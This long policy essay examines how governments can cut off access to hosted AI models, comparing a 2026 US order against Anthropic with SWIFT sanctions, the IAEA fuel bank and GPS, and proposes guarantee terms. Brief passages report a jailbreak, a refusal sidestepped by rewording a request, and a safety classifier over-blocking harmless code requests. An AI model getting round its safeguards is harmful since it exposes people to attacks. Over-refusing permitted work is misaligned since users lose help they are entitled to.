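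The EU's own sanctions decisions usually expire after 12 months. *The adoption of EU sanctions*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that governments adopt, renew and lift sanctions by consensus. So all 27 governments must agree to lift a ban before it expires, but a single government can end it at the next renewal by refusing to extend it.

### Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2022

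| | Iran, 2012 | Iran, 2018 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | EU governments, unanimously | SWIFT, under threat of US sanctions | EU governments, unanimously |
| Notice | Two days | About five days | Ten days |
| Who lost access | Iranian banks under EU sanctions | "Certain Iranian banks" | Seven banks and their majority-owned Russian subsidiaries |
| Return of access | Many banks in 2016 | None announced | No general return by late 2026 |

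The EU first used SWIFT this way over Iran's nuclear programme. *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP*, which the Council of the EU adopted on 15 March 2012, prohibited providing "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian banks already under EU sanctions. SWIFT announced the same day that it would disconnect them at 16.00 GMT on 17 March, a step it called unprecedented.

SWIFT disconnected the banks six days before the date of the second legal act, the regulation of 23 March that it now cites as the basis for the disconnection. In its announcement, SWIFT relied on the Council's decision and on the Belgian Treasury's confirmation that it had to comply. Belgium, as SWIFT's home state, therefore had a part in the procedure after all, but only by interpreting a decision it had already voted for.

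Sources disagree about how many banks lost access. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number at about 30, while FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions on Iran, counted the central bank and 15 others. FDD also argues that legislation in the US Congress was the main cause of the cut-off. If so, the 2012 cut-off was less of a European decision than the official documents suggest.

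Many of the banks returned in January 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran led the EU to take them off its list. A bank could also ask the Council to reconsider its listing, or sue in the EU's General Court. Bank Mellat won its case in January 2013, but the Council appealed, and the bank stayed on the list until the deal took effect three years later.

The EU also moved quickly against Russia, which invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By 1 March, all 27 governments had agreed to cut seven Russian banks, including VTB, off from SWIFT. Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) was published on 2 March and took effect on 12 March. The ten days gave European companies some time to settle payments, but also gave the Russian banks time to prepare. The list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because Europeans used them to pay for energy. The EU cut off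 Sberbank in June.

Later packages cut off smaller banks. The 21st removed another 33 institutions from SWIFT, and governments adopted it two weeks after the Commission presented it in July 2026 (Crypto Valley Journal's *EU sanctions package targets crypto services of entire third countries*). On 23 November the Commission proposed removing about 60 more (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*). As of 24 November, the proposal still needed the member states' approval (*60 банків без SWIFT і понад 70 суден під санкціями*, 2026, from the Ukrainian financial site Minfin). Russian banks have therefore had public warning that more cut-offs are likely.

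Russia built its own messaging network. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the EU banned dealings with four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan that had helped Russia evade sanctions or connected to that network. A state that cuts off a service may later punish others for using the substitute.

### Washington's threat in 2018

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, but the EU stayed in it and no EU law required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. On 2 November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said he had told SWIFT to cut off, "as soon as technologically feasible", any Iranian bank that the United States designated, or face American sanctions itself (transcript in Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*, 2018). His legal basis was a 2012 law that allows sanctions on companies providing financial messaging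 to Iran's central bank and certain other Iranian banks, according to *How will the re-imposition of sanctions on November 5, 2018* (2018), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

The EU had tried to stop SWIFT from complying. Its blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions (Reuters, *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System*, 2018). SWIFT nevertheless announced on 5 November that it was suspending some Iranian banks to protect the stability of the global financial system, without mentioning the American threat. It may have chosen this wording because openly obeying the United States would have meant admitting that it was breaking EU law. The banks were to go offline the following weekend (Gulf News, *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability, integrity of global financial system’*).

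The European Commission called SWIFT's decision on Iranian banks "regrettable" (The Algemeiner's *EU Says SWIFT Decision on Iran Banks Regrettable* (2018)). No EU government had voted for the decision or could veto it. SWIFT and the large banks that own it need American business, so the threat of losing that business outweighed the EU's blocking statute.

*U.S. Reimposes the Second Round of Iran Sanctions* (Hurd, 2018) relays reports that Mnuchin opposed cutting off every Iranian bank, partly because Europeans might then build an alternative to SWIFT that the United States could not use. France, Germany and Britain set up a separate payment company, INSTEX, in 2019. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. The disagreement between the EU and the United States ended in September 2025, when the EU reimposed its own nuclear sanctions, which again bar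 European companies from providing messaging services to listed Iranian banks (Steptoe, *The EU reimposes nuclear related sanctions on Iran*).

### A model developer in SWIFT's position

Like Anthropic, SWIFT must obey the authorities where it is incorporated, but it can much more easily cut off some customers and keep the rest. Every bank on its network has a code and a verified identity, so the EU could name seven banks to cut off, whereas Anthropic could not tell Canadians from Americans in June. A developer could apply a list of named customers to businesses, but it would struggle to do the same for members of the public.

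A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so the bank cannot switch to another network alone. The Nairobi hospital can change models even if no other hospital does. Losing one model is therefore less serious than losing SWIFT, provided another supplier is willing to sell the hospital a model that is nearly as good.

Unanimity protects an outsider only if a government inside the group objects. Iran and Russia had no vote, and Kenya would have none if the EU used this procedure against customers of a European model. Kenya would need only one of the 27 governments to object, which is much easier than finding a majority. That government might want something in return, as Hungary did.

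Requiring a European vote would not prevent American pressure either. If Washington wanted Mistral, a French AI developer, to cut off a customer, it could threaten the company with sanctions or the loss of American chips and cloud services. If Mistral gave in, the customer would lose access without any vote in Brussels. An agreement that requires a group's consent would need to protect the developer from such threats, perhaps by promising to cover its losses. The blocking statute, by contrast, mainly threatened SWIFT with a second penalty.

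### Uranium for a country that nobody will supply

Most nuclear power plants need uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent uranium-235. Few countries can enrich uranium, and a supplier may refuse to sell for political reasons. A buyer can protect itself by building its own enrichment plant, but such a plant can also make material for bombs. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to reduce the need for such plants.

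In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a nuclear fuel bank if governments contributed another $100 million. They did, and the IAEA's 35-member board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Some developing countries feared that rich states would use the bank as an argument against uranium enrichment elsewhere, so the rules do not require a buyer to give up its right to enrich.

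The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which arrived in late 2019 from the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom. This is enough to run one large reactor for about three years. An IAEA member state may buy from it on three conditions:

- The supply of fuel to one of its power plants has been disrupted by exceptional circumstances, and it cannot get uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
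- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the board is not considering any problem with its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for military use.
- It has a safeguards agreement in force that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.

The IAEA's director general applies these conditions, and the board does not vote on each request. The buyer pays the market price, which lets the agency refill the store. Board members could still use the second condition for political reasons, keeping a state ineligible by keeping a question about its safeguards open. But a supplier cannot veto a sale because it dislikes the buyer's government.

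Kazakhstan stores the uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. Under an agreement signed in 2015, the IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan must keep it safe and let the agency ship it out. Kazakhstan has no say over who receives it. Because the country is landlocked, the IAEA also signed transit agreements with Russia and China, and either country could in practice make a delivery difficult. The uranium must then go to a factory that makes fuel for the buyer's type of reactor, and the bank does not guarantee that a factory will accept the order.

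No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. The commercial market may have worked well, or suppliers may see less point in a political cut-off when the customer can get fuel from the bank instead. The record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### A bank for models

Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated access guarantees first in their proposed strategy for dependent states. They do not propose a fuel bank for AI, but the IAEA's rules would be a useful model for such a guarantee. Governments could agree in advance on who qualifies, keep a reserve outside the supplier's control and let an official release it without another vote. The Nairobi hospital would then depend on published conditions instead of on finding allies during a dispute.

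A reserve of models would be much harder to maintain than a reserve of uranium, because a stored model falls behind newer ones within months, while stored uranium keeps its value for decades if someone looks after the cylinders. A copy of the best model of late 2023 would be weaker today than open-weight models that anybody can download. Developers would have to deposit each new model, probably soon after release, or the bank would be left with models nobody needed.

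The IAEA could also buy uranium from willing sellers, while the leading AI developers do not sell copies of their best weights. A state that received a model's weights could copy them indefinitely, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel. A model bank would therefore do better to keep the weights and answer users' requests itself. A reactor operator usually has months before the next refuelling, but the hospital might lose access without warning, so the bank would need chips on standby.

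The first condition would also cause trouble. Uranium of the right grade is interchangeable, so it is fairly clear when a buyer cannot get any. The hospital could nearly always find another model, and officials would have to decide how much worse that model must be before the hospital could use the bank. If the supplier had cut off access because the original model was dangerous, officials would also have to decide whether the bank should release that same model.

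### GPS and its deliberate errors

The US military operates the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast time signals. A receiver works out its position from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. It sends nothing back, so the US government cannot cut off an individual foreign user. Until 2000, the government made the free civilian signal less accurate for everyone who relied on it by adding errors that only military receivers could remove. During that time, a civilian receiver was typically accurate to within about 100 metres.

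President Clinton announced the end of selective availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, on 1 May 2000, and accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. He said the United States had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region if its security required it. In 2007 the government decided that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. It gave up a control that affected everyone once it had a narrower one. Reliable filters might similarly lead governments to give up broad cut-offs of AI models.

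Degrading the GPS signal is similar to a developer quietly sending some customers' requests to a weaker model. But GPS users knew about the errors, and engineers could measure them by comparing GPS readings with a known location on the ground. A hospital has no equivalent reference for checking a model's summary of a patient's record.

The United States also gave foreign users of GPS an assurance of continued access. In 1994 it told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that it would provide the civilian signal free of charge for the foreseeable future and expected to give at least six years' notice before ending it. American law now requires the defence secretary to keep the civilian service running worldwide. Foreign governments cannot veto a withdrawal, and the United States said only that it "expected" to give notice, but no foreign customer of Anthropic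 has a promise of comparable length. Airlines needed long notice because they keep their equipment for decades. A developer that replaces its models every few months could hardly promise six years of one model, but it could promise access to a model of similar quality.

### Why Europe built Galileo

The European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian-run navigation system, in 1999. GPS improved the following year, but the main argument for Galileo remained: Europe still depended on a military system that another government could restrict. The Pentagon objected that Galileo's signals might interfere with military GPS. EU transport ministers nevertheless approved Galileo's development in March 2002. In 2004, the EU and the United States agreed on signals that let each jam the other's civilian service in a conflict zone without losing its own military one. Galileo's first services did not begin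 until December 2016.

In July 2019 Galileo failed for almost a week because of a technical fault on the ground. Most users barely noticed, because their phones also received GPS. European users are safer with two systems mainly because one receiver can use both and switch automatically. Software can switch between AI models too, but two models may summarise the same medical record differently, so a hospital would have to test the second model in advance.

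EU member states can jointly restrict Galileo in a crisis. Under a 2021 Council decision, the Council decides unanimously what instructions to give the EU's space agency if the system or its use threatens the security of the EU or a member state. If there is no time for a Council decision, the High Representative can issue provisional instructions alone, which the Council must then confirm, change or revoke as soon as possible. This is close to the emergency suspension that the United States and Kenya could agree on, except that all the parties are inside the EU. Kenya has no part in the decision, even though phones there use Galileo every day.

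Galileo also has an encrypted service for governments, the Public Regulated Service, which should keep working when the EU restricts the open signals. Britain helped to pay for it, but after leaving the EU it needed an agreement to give its armed forces access and did not negotiate one. It set aside £92 million to plan its own system, then dropped the design in 2020. British phones still use Galileo's open signal. A shared AI developer could separate its services in the same way, so a state that left would lose the protected model but its hospitals would keep the ordinary one. In an emergency, however, the members might switch off the ordinary model first.

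## What withdrawal costs developers and dependent states

Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building their own alternatives to GPS, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. How much a dependent state should spend on guarding against the loss of a hosted AI model depends partly on what that loss would cost. The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence so far, but neither the company nor the US government appears to have published an estimate of the damage.

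### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's revenue grew to $11.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 June, about two and a half times as much as in the quarter before, according to figures in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The suspension took Fable 5, the model on general sale, offline for the last two and a half weeks of that quarter. Anthropic probably lost little of its existing income, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

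Revenue rose another 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers this slow for Anthropic and mainly blames unpopular models and stronger competition. Neither quarter's total shows what the company would have earned without the order.

The effect on investors is even harder to measure. FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* describes a fall in the price of a contract that tracked Anthropic's value before its shares went on sale. Traders held only about $8.6 million of these contracts, while Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the order cut the chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent, mainly because regulators would take longer to review Anthropic's description of the risk.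 Anthropic nevertheless filed its prospectus publicly in October.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence that customers left. By 30 September more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and by Anthropic's measure its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. These figures rule out a mass departure, but they do not count the foreign governments and firms that decided after June not to sign up.

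The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models. Lutnick exempted them after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic does not appear to have said how many people this affected or what work stopped. The order may also make it harder to recruit foreign engineers, who may hesitate to take a job that a letter from the Commerce Department could suddenly make impossible. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, write that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

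If developers start checking nationality, their customers will bear part of the cost. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may need controls on API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents that pass prompts to a restricted model. Suppose a Canadian contractor at a Chicago bank asks the bank's own assistant a question, and the assistant sends it to Fable 5. Under a new order like Lutnick's, the bank might have broken export rules even though the contractor never opened Fable 5. To prevent this, the bank would have to record every user's nationality and send some requests to another model. How much that would cost is unknown.

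### Whether disclosure invites an order

A developer that publishes its model's dangers gives officials a reason to restrict it. Anthropic announced that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this kind of ability reportedly led to the June order. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

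The evidence for this argument is mixed. The order's immediate trigger was a jailbreak that Amazon found, and the White House also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Anthropic's earlier warnings made the order harder to fight. Experts who took Anthropic's side told the White House that Fable 5 was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* points out that saying so risked giving up the moral high ground.

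If developers decide it is safer not to report dangerous abilities, governments will learn about them later, perhaps from an attack. Developers may also let fewer outsiders test their models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend protecting developers from liability when they disclose AI-enabled attacks. Liability protection would not stop an export order, so a government that wants developers to be candid should also promise them a chance to repair a reported fault before issuing one, except in an emergency.

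### Interrupted work and weaker defences

Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the two models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. Nobody seems to have counted these businesses. An order against a model that firms had used for a year would interrupt far more work than one against a three-day-old model.

The clearest complaint came from computer security. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic gave the research behind the order to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. When Fable 5 refused to review flawed code, the researchers had asked it to fix the code instead, a request that defenders make every day. Anthropic chose the reviewer, but its repaired classifier later blocked more harmless programming requests, as one would expect from her argument.

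Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reports that Canada's government gained access to Mythos in June and lost it on the 12th. None of these accounts describes an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost a model. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves write that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, so an unpatched server was probably a bigger danger to most ministries in June than losing Mythos.

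That could change as attackers get better tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

Dependent states may also have lost bargaining power, which is even harder to measure. Every government that negotiates with Washington now knows that the United States can end access overnight and restore it to some countries before others. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that the United States may ask for concessions in return for continued access, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the UAE has accepted. There is no public evidence that Washington demanded such concessions from its allies in June.

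The United States also loses influence if customers leave. RUSI expects restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face.

### A cheaper goal than a national frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependent states should give up on training frontier models and make sure they always have a model that is good enough. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, because better algorithms halve the computing power it needs about every eight months. A determined state can therefore match last year's frontier models, but it will stay behind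 the current ones.

Their alternative combines diplomacy with computers that the state controls. Governments would negotiate for advance consultation, remedies, exemptions for allies, and published criteria for restrictions. In return, they could offer what the producers need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Kenya has nothing comparable to offer and would have to bargain as part of a group.

Each state would also run models on its own territory for government offices and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year. Small states could share the computers, as European countries already do with supercomputers. In his memorandum of 5 June, Trump similarly told US security agencies to use several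 suppliers and keep control of their systems.

These rough orders of magnitude look plausible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost around $2 million. A second site, electricity, engineers and replacement chips would raise the cost of a national service to tens of millions of dollars.

Building domestic computing capacity does not secure access to a foreign company's model. The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, but British users still lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

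Sharing computers lowers the cost but creates a new dependency. If Kenya used a regional centre in Rwanda, the Rwandan government could switch the centre off. Kenya should at least keep its own copy of the weights and enough chips for its most urgent work. Both would also help it negotiate, because a government that can survive a cut-off has less reason to accept bad terms.

### Whether the danger justifies the expense

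Access returned in under three weeks, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it, and they point to the administration's reported say over other developers' customers. But no second order of this kind appears to have become public since then, so critics could reasonably call the June order an exception.

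Preparing for another withdrawal order can be worthwhile even if a state does not expect one. Suppose a three-week outage would cost a ministry $10 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. That would justify a contract with a second supplier and perhaps a small local installation, but a $100 million data centre would need other uses to justify its cost.

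Other critics expect such controls to fail because models spread. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a control can do harm for months or years before it fails. The comparison also fits hosted models poorly, because anyone could write an encryption program from a published method, but Fable 5's users had nothing to copy. If attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere, the control no longer protects anybody but still cuts off the hospital in Nairobi.

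### How good an open-weight fallback is

If open-weight models were as good as hosted ones, losing a hosted model would hardly matter. The best public test of this is a study of hacking ability by the British and American governments' testing institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one part, the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. They measured how far each model got towards turning each flaw into a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. In the other part, the models had to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

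| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the first part overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The testers called the results preliminary. The test network had no active defenders, and the American models ran without their usual safeguards.

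The gap of 0 against 20 is serious for a security team that needs to know whether a flaw is dangerous, but it hardly matters to an office that summarises letters. Much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model either. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

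There is little newer evidence. UK AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 itself once the weights were public. Moonshot has since released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but no results seem to have followed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute had already found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank this year. OpenAI has released Astra since then, so the gap may have widened again.

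### If Washington or Beijing restricts open models

In July, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models alarmed many American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and a joint statement two days later from a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The group argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the other side in Washington that week.

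The letter asked for stricter rules on services that foreign companies operate, but not on published weights that American firms run themselves. If Washington ignored that distinction, it could order American cloud companies to stop hosting the model, though a copy on a ministry's own machines in Nairobi would keep working. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing their next models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese targets. The ministry's copy would then slowly fall behind newer models from elsewhere.

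Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative drives people to unsupervised services. His evidence includes a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff used forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade workplace bans, but not that states would evade export controls. His point about poorer countries is stronger, because many governments have nothing better than ordinary servers, which can run small open-weight models.

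A stored copy also has limits. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) does not count a model as fully sovereign if its training data or methods are secret, since nobody else can rebuild it. The safeguards on a downloaded model are weak. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

### The case for a fast national power

Suppose a new jailbreak lets criminals use a hosted model to break into the computer systems of ten hospitals a day. If five governments need three days to agree on a suspension, the criminals break into 30 more. The home state could stop them within hours, because it can order the developer to act and may hold secret evidence it cannot share with allies. If the home state were wrong, users would have lost a few days of work, which is usually easier to repair than a stolen database or a hospital without computers.

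This is a good argument for letting one government start a suspension, but a weaker one for letting it continue the suspension for weeks without review, since allies can examine the evidence while the model is off. Acting quickly also helps only if the attackers depend on the hosted model, and Anthropic's tests suggested that in June attackers could have used Kimi K2.7 instead.

A power to withdraw access quickly would do less damage if the developer could apply it selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to build systems that let national cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency responders in allied states keep access when others lose it. Someone would have to vet these users in advance, because an attacker would try to pass as one of them.

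### A ministry with three models

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and to keep one open-weight fallback. Suppose Kenya's health ministry sends 1,000 requests an hour, day and night, to an American hosted model. It also has a contract with a French supplier for 400 requests an hour, which the supplier can double within three days. An open-weight model on the ministry's own machines can handle 300 an hour. Staff have tested both substitutes and send urgent messages, such as reports of disease outbreaks, to the local model first.

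| Time after the order | Immediate cut-off | 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Every request fails and unfinished jobs stop | Nothing fails |
| Hour 1 | The local model takes over urgent work; 1,000 requests are waiting | The ministry asks the French supplier for more capacity |
| Hour 4 | The French model starts; 3,100 are waiting | Staff compare the models' answers to old requests |
| Hour 24 | 9,100 are waiting | No backlog |
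| Hour 72 | The French supplier doubles its limit; 23,500 are waiting | The extra capacity is ready, and staff move one task at a time |
| Day 13 | The backlog is gone | Most tasks have moved |
| Day 30 | Routine work is normal, but security checks are weaker | The American model stops, and only the security checks get worse |

With an immediate cut-off, the two substitutes handle 700 of the 1,000 requests that arrive each hour from the fourth hour, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After the third day they handle 1,100 an hour and the backlog shrinks by 100 an hour. If the second supplier were American and the order covered it too, 700 of every 1,000 requests would go unanswered until the order ended, and with no substitute, even the outbreak reports would wait.

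Thirty days' notice prevents almost all of the disruption, but it leaves the model running for 30 days. That delay is acceptable when a developer retires a product or a government changes its trade policy, but not when criminals are using the model to attack hospitals, so a guarantee has to treat emergencies separately.

### Terms of a useful guarantee

The ministry, the developer and the two governments could agree on the following terms.

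1. The guarantee covers every model that the ministry uses from this developer, including later versions, on every cloud platform.
2. The ministry gets 30 days' written notice before its access ends or its service becomes worse.
3. The American government may suspend access immediately only if it states in writing that waiting would probably cause serious harm. It sends Kenya its evidence at the same time.
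4. An immediate suspension ends after 72 hours unless a reviewer whom both governments chose in advance confirms the danger.
5. The developer blocks only the dangerous functions if it can separate them. Hospitals and the national cybersecurity agency keep full access unless they are the source of the danger.
6. Within an hour, the developer offers its best unaffected older model, at the same volume and for no more money.
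7. The ministry pays nothing for a service it does not receive. After 72 hours, a fund that the developer has paid into covers the extra cost of using another supplier.
8. The American government lists what must change before access returns. Once it lifts the suspension, the developer restores the service within 24 hours on the old terms.
9. For 90 days after any withdrawal, the ministry can download its records, instructions and test results.
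10. Neither the developer nor the American government will try to stop the ministry from storing open weights or buying from a competitor.
11. Twice a year, on an agreed date, the developer cuts the ministry off for four hours so that it can test its substitutes.

The developer could put the older model, the payments, the downloads and the practice cut-offs into an ordinary contract. Only the American government can promise notice of its own orders, and Congress or a later president could override that promise. A Kenyan ministry with little to offer the American government should therefore start with the developer. The practice cut-offs would cost the developer almost nothing, and they would let the ministry test at a quiet time whether its local model can handle 300 requests an hour.
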